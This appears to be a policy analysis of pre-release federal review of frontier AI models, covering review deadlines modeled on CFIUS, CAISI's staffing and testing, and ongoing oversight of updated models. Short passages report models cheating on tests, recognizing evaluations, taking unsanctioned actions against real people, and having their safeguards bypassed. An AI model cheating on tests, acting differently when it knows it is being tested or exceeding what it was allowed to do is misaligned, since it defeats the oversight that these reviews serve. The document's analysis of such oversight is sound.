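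These figures understate the wait. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 annual report key takeaways* (2026) points out that they count only days when the statutory clock was running. A government shutdown stopped the clock from October 1 to November 12, 2025. A funding lapse at parts of the Department of Homeland Security, one of CFIUS's member departments, then stopped it for another 76 days, from February 14 to April 30, 2026, for cases still open from the year before.

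An AI committee with nine members would have the same problem, while a single office would depend only on its own budget. Either way, Congress would have to decide what happens to reviews during a shutdown. Pausing the review deadline could let a budget dispute delay a model's release for months. But if the deadline still applied and a lack of response counted as approval, the developer could release a model that nobody had examined because the testers were on furlough.

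Parties also restarted the review clock in 2025 by withdrawing 61 notices and refiling 51 of them. Refiled notices made up 25 percent of all notices, up from 20 percent in 2024 and 18 percent in 2023, by Clifford Chance's count. CFIUS counts each refiling as a new notice. If the parties to a deal withdraw on day 85, refile at once and get clearance on day 45 of the second round, the review has taken 130 days, but neither notice has exceeded the limit.

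Most of the parties who withdrew did so after the committee told them that the deal posed a risk, because they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. So the slowest cases are often slow because of bargaining. The same could easily happen with AI models. A lab and the government can agree on every test result and still argue for weeks about the safeguards, and hiring more testers would not prevent that delay.

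Few deals seem to fail because of delay. Parties abandoned only ten notices in 2025, seven of them after the committee found a risk it could not resolve or proposed conditions they would not accept. They dropped the other three for commercial reasons, which may have included the wait. The figures exclude buyers who looked at the process and never made an offer.

### The clocks side by side

| Clock | Where it comes from | When it starts | What happens at the end |
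|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Rasser's proposal, for emergencies | Someone reports a credible and acute threat | The agency can impose a temporary order |
| 30 days | Executive Order 14409 | The government gets access to the model | The developer can give the model to trusted partners |
| 30 days | Rasser's proposal, for new models | The developer submits the model | The developer can presumably release it if the agency has not acted |
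| 90 days | S. 5616 | The office accepts the developer's notice | The office should have finished, but the bill attached no consequence to lateness |
| 105 days | CFIUS | The notice is complete | The President should have decided |

The 72 hours are for checking one claim about a model, so they are a poor guide to how long a full review takes. The 105 days overstate the length of most reviews because they include time for a presidential decision, which only two of the 2025 cases reached. For a new model, the realistic options are 30 days or 90 days.

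Under the order, a public launch typically follows the partner stage, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If a lab used the full 30 days and then held a 13-day partner stage, the length of GPT-5.6's preview, it would launch on day 43.

For comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI have recently released new models roughly every two months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The gap was shorter in the autumn. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Mowshowitz (2026), writing that day in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dated the technical report on Opus 5.5 to six weeks earlier. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, followed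 it with GPT-6, and released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, an average of about two months between releases.

Each of these gaps is long enough for a 30-day review but too short for a 90-day one. Even with a 90-day review, a lab could launch more often than every 90 days, because reviews can overlap. Suppose a lab submits one model on March 1 and the next on May 16, 76 days later. With a 90-day review, it launches them on May 30 and August 14, still 76 days apart, so customers get each model later but get new ones as often as before.

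On May 30, however, the lab would be launching a model whose successor had been finished for two weeks. It might prefer to skip every other release and submit bigger improvements less often. That would make the reviewer's job harder, since a small change from a model it has already examined is easier to judge than a large one.

### How many models would be open at once

By Little's law, the average number of cases in progress equals the number of submissions per year times the number of days each review takes, divided by 365.

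Nobody knows how many models developers would submit, so these estimates assume either 20 or 60 a year. Twenty might mean five labs with four models each. Sixty might mean more labs, or a rule that counts some updates as new models. With 20 submissions a year, an office would have about 1.6 open cases at a time if reviews took 30 days and 4.9 if they took 90. With 60, it would have about 4.9 and 14.8, respectively.

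That caseload is manageable by CFIUS standards. Applying the same formula to the committee's 2025 averages gives roughly 37 notices and 12 declarations open at any moment. Even the heaviest AI scenario is less than a third of that, although a model that needs laboratory testing will probably take more work to review than a typical takeover.

A longer deadline means more cases are open at once, but it doesn't add work. If testing one model takes 200 person-days (another assumption), then 60 models take 12,000 person-days a year whether the deadline is 30 or 90 days. But 30 days include only about 21 working days, so the office would need nine or ten people working on each model at once. With 90 days, it would need about three.

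A short deadline therefore makes it harder to handle submissions that arrive close together. If submissions arrived at random, an office that averaged 1.6 open cases would have four or more on about one day in twelve, and would need about 40 testers on those days. In practice, labs don't launch at random. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in the middle two weeks of November, and an office staffed for the average would have had to rush one of the reviews or miss a deadline.

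### How far the frontier moves during a review

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

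That is about 110 days, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) over a review of *d* days. The factor is about 1.1 for the 14 days that some in the industry wanted, 1.2 for 30 days, 1.8 for 90 and 1.9 for 105.

The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. If every release had come out 30 days later, the best one today would have a horizon of about 22 hours. With a 90-day delay, it would be about 15 hours.

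As AI progress speeds up, the frontier moves further during a review of fixed length. Cotra describes the trend from 2019 through 2025 as a little less than two doublings a year. At that pace, the frontier moved by a factor of about 1.4 during a 90-day review. Progress is now faster, so a review would have to end in about 54 days to keep the factor that low. The deadline in S. 5616 looked reasonable when senators wrote it in 2024, but the frontier would now move considerably further before it expired.

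*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error of that size in the 3.6-month estimate would put the 90-day factor between 1.7 and 1.9. The horizons themselves were much less certain. The reanalysis also did not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

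A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If the companies' data are the better guide, a 90-day review holds back much less than the factor of 1.8 suggests.

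### Why the factor does not measure the harm

Even with a perfect estimate of the factor, we would not know how much harm a delay does. A model that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long is not 1.8 times as useful, and equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

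The factor also counts a delay as a halt in progress, even though the lab keeps working. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones. A release review would not slow work on those models, so it would widen the gap between what the lab can use and what everyone else can. The delay would therefore hurt the lab less, and protect the public less, than it seems.

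The effect of a delay also depends on who else has to wait. If every leading lab waits 30 days, none of them loses its place, but customers have to wait longer for the better model. A lab loses ground only to rivals outside the review, such as foreign developers, and the risk depends on how far behind they are. A 30-day delay would not let a rival three months behind catch up, but a 90-day delay could let it launch on the same day.

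Finally, the factor of 1.8 applies to the danger as well as the benefit, so someone who fears what the next model could do for hackers would cite it as a reason to review the model before release.

### Can a lab absorb the delay?

Labs already test their models before launch, and the government can test at the same time. The review would then delay a launch only by the time it runs past the lab's planned date.

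Suppose a lab starts its final tests on September 1 and plans to launch on October 15. If the government gets the model the same day testing starts, a 30-day review ends on October 1 and doesn't delay the launch, while a 90-day review ends on November 30 and delays it by 46 days.

That assumes the model the government gets is close enough to the one the public will get. In its framework, the White House reportedly asks for a version as close to the release as possible, and developers often adjust safeguards until shortly before release. If the lab waits until October 1 to hand over a near-final version, the 30-day review delays the release by 16 days and the 90-day review delays it by 76. A sensible compromise would be for the government to test the underlying model early and check the safeguards at the end, though this would mean doing some work twice.

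CFIUS is trying something similar with its Known Investor pilot, which collects detailed information from investors who file often, before they have a deal to submit. A fast-track program should follow in 2027, according to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This approach should suit AI even better, because the same few labs would submit model after model. An office could examine a lab's security, staff and testing methods once a year, and spend the 30 days on what is new.

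A lab can also plan for a delay it knows about. It can give customers a later date, book computing power to match and avoid promising a launch date it doesn't control. Nobody could plan for the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5, which hit businesses already relying on the model. A 30-day notice period before launch would have been a minor nuisance to the same businesses. Opponents can fairly answer that planning only spares people the surprise. A hospital that could have used the new model to fix its software in September still has to wait until October, unless it is one of the trusted partners.

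### Does a short clock just move the work?

If officials need 60 days and the law gives them 30, they may ask to see the model a month before the developer formally submits it. The developer could refuse, but probably won't if it wants a favorable decision. S. 5616 would have made this easy, because officials could have delayed accepting the notice.

Filers usually send CFIUS a draft before the formal notice. In 2025 the committee took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft and 3.44 to accept a formal notice. Together these waits averaged less than two weeks, not counting the time lawyers spent preparing the draft or answering the comments, which could be much longer.

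There is better evidence that a tight limit pushes work into a later stage. In 2018 Congress lengthened the committee's first stage from 30 days to 45. The share of notices that went on to an investigation fell from 73 percent in 2017 and 69 percent in 2018 to 49 percent in 2019. The mix of deals may also have changed, but it looks as if many cases had needed five or six weeks and went into a second stage because the law allowed only four. Under an AI law with a 30-day limit and no second stage, officials would have to approve a hard case too early, refuse it to be safe, or start talks before the formal review begins.

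A law could keep the 30-day limit for most models and allow one extension, with written reasons, for a model that shows a specific danger. I would therefore not conclude that the limit should be longer for all models. CFIUS used its 15-day extension eight times in 2025, up from twice in 2024, which suggests that officials will use an extension more often once they get used to it.

### What would show who is right

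Four dates for each model would answer most of this:

- when the government first received any version of it
- when the lab finished its own tests
- when officials gave their answer
- when the public got the model

If officials usually answer before the lab has finished testing, the objection that review would delay releases is weak. If they usually answer weeks later, the objection is right, and the gap is the length of the delay. If first contact between labs and officials keeps moving earlier and launches slip while the formal review stays at 30 days, then the 30-day figure leaves out review work done beforehand. Earlier contact without later launches would be a good sign, because it would mean that the government's tests overlap with the lab's.

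Outsiders have almost none of these dates now. Congress already requires CFIUS to report how long it takes to comment on drafts, and to explain why if the average exceeds ten business days. An AI law could copy that rule and also require reporting of the total time from the first draft to the final answer, including time added by refilings and government shutdowns.

The benefit of waiting needs to be measured too. The order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities could report how many serious flaws the trusted partners fixed using a new model before its public release. Hundreds of fixes in a month would probably justify the wait, but only three would give the lab a good case for launching sooner.

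## Do the agencies have the expertise to judge a frontier model?

Federal agencies have most of the expertise a review would need, but no single agency has all of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which leads the government's unclassified testing of AI models, has about 30 employees and no permanent director. CAISI recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration began calling AI "super intelligence".

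### Who knows what

A reviewer has to test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, and judge whether its safeguards would stop customers from using them. The reviewer needs classified information about weapons and foreign hackers to know which abilities matter most. The reviewer also has to protect the unreleased model from theft.

| Agency | What it knows | Its role in testing models |
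|---|---|---|
| CAISI | How to test models and their safeguards | Leads unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | How foreign governments break into networks | Helps write the classified hacking benchmark, and its director decides which models are covered |
| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear weapons, and how to run classified computers | CAISI is supposed to coordinate with the department |
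| Homeland Security | What hackers could damage, such as power grids and hospitals | Its cybersecurity agency helps write the benchmark |
| Health agencies | Diseases, and how to handle them safely | None specified in CAISI's mandate |

*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes biosecurity in CAISI's mandate but doesn't name a health agency among the departments CAISI should work with. CAISI can still ask one for help, but it would be better to arrange that before a review starts.

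Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, would be an odd choice to lead reviews of frontier models. Its staff know about investors, ownership and sanctions, which helps them assess a foreign takeover but not malware. Even for CFIUS reviews, the threat analysis comes from outside the department. Treasury could handle AI reviews the same way, managing the schedule and referring technical questions to others, but nearly all the questions about a model release are technical.

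Treasury already has more influence over AI than its expertise suggests. The 2026 executive order made it one of three leaders of the work on the classified benchmark. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access to its models in June. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but Transformer concludes that this had little effect on the outcome. No law requires officials or developers to listen to CAISI, so more experts alone would not lead to better decisions.

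### Thirty people and $15 million

In July, Rasser put CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations.

Sources disagree about CAISI's annual budget mainly because some include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its annual total to about $15 million. In November, more than a month into fiscal 2027, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), still put the allocation at $10 million a year. Unless Congress adds money, CAISI will presumably have a third less to spend each year once the loan runs out.

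CAISI's staff have a good reputation. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But its leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some hope this will bring the center more money and attention, while critics fear that the White House will soften or bury its findings. If people distrust those findings, CAISI's reviews won't be much use even if its tests are good.

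In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI's own list of publications includes later reports on three Chinese models, so the AP overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. But the list includes no later reports on American models, which are the kind a release review would mostly produce.

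Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models have become narrower. In August, Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)). CAISI's July report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 has no section on either.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than three times CAISI's staff. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, the AP at about eight times and Rasser at roughly ten. The first two estimates nearly agree once the loan is counted, since six times CAISI funding of $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems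 privately, but a team less than a third the size would also probably find fewer.

### How much would be enough?

| Budget or proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI's fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| The same, with this year's share of the loan | About $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year |
| S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill | $50 million, with 50 specially paid posts |
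| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| UK AISI's current budget, by the estimates above | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| Institute for Progress | About $84 million a year |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year |

The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act in June. The bill would authorize $20 million for CAISI, an amount its sponsor, Obernolte, called "insufficient." He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that limits how much such a bill can authorize. Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI needed. Sexton wants at least $100 million, as does the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration. The President's science adviser has told lawmakers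 that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The larger estimates are for a different kind of office. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, describes an office with 80 to 150 technical staff, an emergency response team and a highly secure computing center. The Institute for Progress estimate, which Rasser cites, is for an "equipped" CAISI.

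A rough calculation suggests that $20 million would be too little for a mandatory review. If, as before, one model takes 200 person-days to test and a tester works 220 days a year, 20 models a year would need about 18 full-time testers, and 60 would need about 55. CAISI could test 20 models a year if more than half its staff did nothing else, but it also writes guidance and studies foreign AI. Even with that many testers, it would be short of people when several models arrived together.

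Funding will help only if CAISI can hire the right people, and AI labs pay far more than the government. This is why S. 5616 included specially paid posts. The House bill limits the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, and Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove that limit. If Congress raised the budget but kept a low limit, CAISI might have too few people to design the tests, even with plenty of computers.

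### What CAISI learned about GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what the center can do. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model on June 16. The assessment is dated July 8, 22 days later, although it cites a market value from July 17.

CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and compared it with American and Chinese models on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. For this comparison, it used versions of the leading American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what they could do.

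The center combined the scores using item response theory, a method from human testing. It gives each model an ability score *θ* and each task a difficulty score *δ*, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))). If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI found the ability and difficulty scores that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its published scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance at a task to 91 percent.

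By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far it gets toward a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, compared with 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an obviously malicious purpose, so a criminal could get its help by not mentioning their intent.

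The assessment's biology test measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. CAISI also didn't test versions with the built-in safeguards removed, although it warned that anyone running the model could remove them. And it limited how much computation the model could use on a task, while a rich attacker could use more.

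Even the scores are less exact than they look. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench as 24 percent instead of 21. The difference doesn't matter in a comparison with Mythos Preview, which scores 57, but it could decide a case if a law set the threshold at 22.

### What a test can miss

Tests become too easy as models improve. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all five models scored at least 95 percent on all three mathematics tests, so those tests could no longer separate them. Scores ranged from 42 to 80 percent on PortBench, a private software test that CAISI wrote. A reviewer has to keep writing hard new tests and keep them secret, which is part of what the extra money would pay for.

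An average can also hide the most important result, because an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps over ten attempts at the simulated network attack. In one attempt it completed all 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, however, so a real one should be harder to break into.

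Some models cheat when tested. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the Z.ai model broke its instructions. If testers don't notice the cheating, they will overestimate the model's skill at the task and may overlook its willingness to break rules.

A model that recognizes a test causes the opposite problem, because it may behave better than it would with a real user. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't easily prove that the model didn't recognize the test.

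More realistic tests also create risks. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. A reviewer therefore needs staff with expertise in containing models as well as measuring them.

A test that finds a dangerous capability is much stronger evidence than one that finds none. If a model builds a working attack, testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with those instructions and that much computing time. A law requiring proof of safety would demand something that no agency can now provide.

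The methods for measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities are also unsettled. Two years after the senators introduced S. 5616, which depended on such a test, CAISI is still collecting comments on draft guidance for these evaluations. Comments are due by February 22, 2027.

### Who should hold the weights?

CAISI can often test a closed model without having a copy of it. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, it tested the American models through cloud services and did not receive the weights. This is the safest arrangement for the developer because the government holds no copy that could leak.

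But some tests require the weights, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the government would then have to store them out of reach of foreign intelligence services. The 2025 memo calls for a facility cut off from outside networks and built to the highest security level on a RAND scale. It could be fairly small, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but would take a long time to build. The memo warns that the government couldn't safely host the weights at all without such a facility, and suggests using the Energy Department's classified computers in the meantime.

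Judging a model is harder when the tests are classified. To ask a model about nuclear weapon design, the government must either send secret questions to the developer's ordinary servers or run the model itself, which requires the developer to hand over the weights. An Energy Department laboratory could protect both the questions and the weights, which may be the best argument for giving the department a large part in the review.

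If several labs deposited unreleased models in one building, though, a spy could steal them all in a single break-in. The reviewer should keep a copy only for tests that need it, and delete it afterward.

### Borrowed staff, outside testers and the labs themselves

The fastest way to add expertise is to borrow employees who have it, as Rasser and the sponsors of S. 5616 proposed. The bill would require at least eight, enough to increase CAISI's staff by about a quarter. They could also bring security clearances, which take a long time to get.

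But borrowed staff eventually return to their own agencies, which may not want to lend their best people. The staff also bring their agencies' interests. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so an NSA employee might want to reserve a model's hacking skill for the government. That could bias a decision about who gets access, even if the test itself was fair.

Outside testers could check the agencies' work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and unlike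 independent verification organizations, they wouldn't take money from the developers they assess.

The extra step would take time, a drawback noted in the proposal. These centers should be reasonably independent of Anthropic or OpenAI, but they depend on the government for their work and the Defense Department would choose them, so they might hesitate to tell the Pentagon it was wrong about a model. Using several centers would help, particularly if each had to give its findings to CAISI as well as to the department that paid for them.

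The labs can test fastest because they know their own models and have the computers ready. The government could start from their results, but GLM-5.2 shows why it shouldn't rely on them alone. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. Z.ai also published no results on hacking or safeguards, so a reviewer who relied on the company would have learned nothing about the main risks.

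A developer facing a safety review would have an incentive to understate its model's abilities, even though overstating them helps sales. It could test the model with weak instructions or too little computing time and accurately report that the model had failed. Nobody reading the results could detect this without rerunning some of the tests.

A rival's tests have a similar problem. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Z.ai's newer model on Anthropic's behalf and got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that comparison, but CAISI's own assessment, published 12 days earlier, also found GLM-5.3 unusually good at hacking for an open-weight model.

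CAISI could usefully check a lab's tests without repeating all of them. It could require the lab to submit its full results and the exact settings. CAISI could then rerun a sample that the lab can't predict and add a few private tests. A team of 30 might manage that for the biggest releases, provided the law gave it access to the model.

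## Can a one-time clearance cover a model that keeps changing?

A foreign investment approved by CFIUS has a closing date and fixed terms. A fund that buys 30 percent of a company and a board seat on July 1 still has both the next summer unless somebody signs another contract, even if the company has changed a lot. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, keeps altering it after release, so the version approved in May might no longer be available to customers in November. Outsiders also keep finding new ways to use and attack the model.

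A single clearance would cover only the version that the government tested. But CFIUS sometimes keeps monitoring a company after a deal closes, and its methods for doing so may be more useful for AI than the initial review.

### One model, one year

Take an invented model called Heron. Training it took more than 10^26 operations, and the law requires a single 30-day review before release.

| Date | What happens | Does the review catch it? |
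|---|---|---|
| January 11 | The lab's engineers start using Heron to write code and run experiments | No |
| April 1 to May 1 | The government tests Heron and clears it, and the lab releases it on May 4 | Yes |
| July 20 | The lab lets Heron browse the web and run programs on customers' computers | Only if testers tried similar tools in April |
| September 14 | A researcher finds a way around the safeguard against malware | Only if testers found it first |
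| November 9 | The lab moves most customers to a smaller, cheaper version with the same name | No |

By April 1 the lab has been using Heron for 80 days, perhaps to help build its next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of external release for this reason. It also warns of a blurry line between "research", which rules tend to exempt, and "deployment", which they cover. The lab could plausibly describe most of Heron's February work as research.

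The July upgrade doesn't touch the weights. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish changes to the model from changes to the system around it. The system includes the standing instructions sent with every request, the classifiers, the tools, and the software that picks which model responds. They argue that current rules focus on the model, while many changes happen in the system. The lab could also give Heron more computing time for each answer, which reliably improves results on many tasks without new training (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

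In September the lab changes nothing. Heron could already help write malware in May, and the only difference is that someone now knows how to get that help. A rule requiring a new review after every update would not trigger one here.

The November version may have been trained with too few operations to count as a covered model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. A smaller model may be less dangerous on its own, but an attacker can afford to run hundreds of copies together.

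Customers might not notice when a company replaces the model behind a name. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to models. All nine publish version identifiers, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the safety report. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it more than once. The study used only public information, so the companies may keep better records in private. A government reviewer would need a legal right to see them.

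### What CFIUS does after a deal closes

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions. Of that year's 207 notices, it cleared 15, about 7 percent, with a new agreement. CFIUS therefore reviews most deals once and continues to oversee only the few that worried it.

Treasury and at least one other agency with relevant expertise monitor each agreement. The company often has to appoint a security officer, and CFIUS expects that officer to be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company present. Agencies can also inspect sites, demand reports and use outside auditors.

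The largest penalty CFIUS lists is $60 million, against T-Mobile. The company had signed an agreement in 2018 over its merger with Sprint. Between August 2020 and June 2021, it failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and was slow to report some of the incidents. The committee resolved the case in 2024, about three years after the violations ended. At the recent pace of one release every two months, an AI lab would have launched about 18 models in that time.

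In another case, an agreement failed because the company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left the post of security director vacant and the board's security committee unable to function. The company paid $8.5 million. An AI agreement that relied on a safety officer would need to stop the lab from firing that officer just before a launch, or at least require the lab to tell the government first.

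Monitoring is also fairly limited. According to the law firm Pillsbury, agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, about one for every six agreements, down from 79 in 2024. The committee's report disclosed no fines for 2025, though Pillsbury notes that there may still have been some. MLex (2026) interprets the drop in inspections as a return to the historical range after a surge under President Biden, and leaves open whether companies will keep complying if inspections decline.

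Agreements also accumulate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) that their number had nearly quadrupled in a decade. Two agencies did most of the monitoring, and CFIUS had no documented process for enforcing the agreements. Freshfields' *After the mitigation boom* (2025) criticizes "zombie" agreements that outlive their purpose while companies keep paying to comply.

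President Trump's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025) promised to end "open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversaries, and to prefer concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time. That makes sense for moving a server or selling a subsidiary, but keeping a changing model safe is ongoing work that a lab can't finish by a set date. An agreement about a hosted model could still expire when the lab withdraws it, which would at least keep the agreement from outlasting the model.

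### A mitigation agreement for Heron

Most of the terms CFIUS uses have a fairly natural counterpart for a hosted model.

| CFIUS term | Version for Heron |
|---|---|
| Only authorized people may reach certain technology | Only named staff may copy the weights or use Heron without its safeguards |
| The government must have no objection before the company moves its data storage | The lab gives ten days' notice before adding a listed tool, and officials may object |
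| The company reports actual or suspected violations | The lab also reports a serious bypass within 72 hours |
| The government approves a security officer | The officer can see a log of every change to Heron |
| Outside auditors check compliance | An auditor checks that customers get a version on the government's list |
| A breach can bring a penalty or a new review | Officials can also order the lab to go back to the last approved version |

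Under this agreement, the lab would announce the July upgrade by July 10. Officials would then have ten days to rerun their hacking tests with the new tools. The lab would report the September bypass by September 17, and the auditor would ask in November why the file behind the name "Heron" had changed. The agreement still wouldn't cover what happened in January, because nobody signs it until the government has reviewed the model.

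Restoring an earlier version of a model is a faster remedy than CFIUS has for mergers, which can take years to undo. A lab can often restore last month's software in hours. But this wouldn't help if the flaw is in the version that was approved.

Congress would have to authorize all this, and the work would be very different from what CFIUS does now. If 20 models a year came with two-year agreements, officials would have 40 agreements to monitor, about a sixth as many as CFIUS does. But CFIUS's agreements rarely change, and it materially modified only four in 2025. If labs had to report one change a month for each of the 40 models, officials would get 480 notices a year, more than twice as many as CFIUS received. Whether the system is workable therefore depends largely on which changes labs must report.

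### What counts as a material change?

CFIUS has a small version of this problem. If the parties to a pending deal change its terms enough, they may have to withdraw their notice and file a new one. But they at least know when they have changed the terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that AI rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining either word. They propose three kinds of trigger, based on a system's components, its capabilities and any drift in its behavior. Each could work for Heron, but each has a different weakness.

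A component trigger would list the parts that matter, such as weights, safeguards and tools. It is the easiest to enforce because the lab knows in advance what it is about to change. However, it would also catch many harmless changes. It could do harm in September, when the lab needs to replace a classifier that isn't working. If the replacement required prior approval, Heron would stay vulnerable while officials reviewed it. Labs should be able to make emergency fixes first and notify officials afterward.

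With a capability trigger, the lab would rerun a fixed set of tests and report any large improvement. This comes closest to what the government cares about, but the scores are noisy. CAISI's two scores for GLM-5.2 differed by three points, which would have set off a two-point trigger even though the model was the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a worse problem, which is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings regulation. The law would have to set the test dates instead of leaving them to the lab.

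Measuring drift means asking a model the same questions before and after an update and comparing the answers. Outsiders can do this cheaply and without the lab's help, so it could expose changes the lab didn't report. But the test might register a friendlier tone as drift, and it would miss a new skill that the questions don't cover. Terms of service at six of the nine companies could also discourage outside testing, because they restrict benchmarking or competitive uses. Abraham and Bucknall want a legal safe harbor for testing in the public interest.

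Whatever kind of change triggers a new review, officials should measure it against the version the government last reviewed. Suppose the law requires a new review when a score rises by five points, and the lab makes five updates that each add three. If officials compare each update with the one before, none triggers a review, although the score rises by 15 points in total. If they compare each update with the reviewed version, the second triggers a review because the score has risen by six points.

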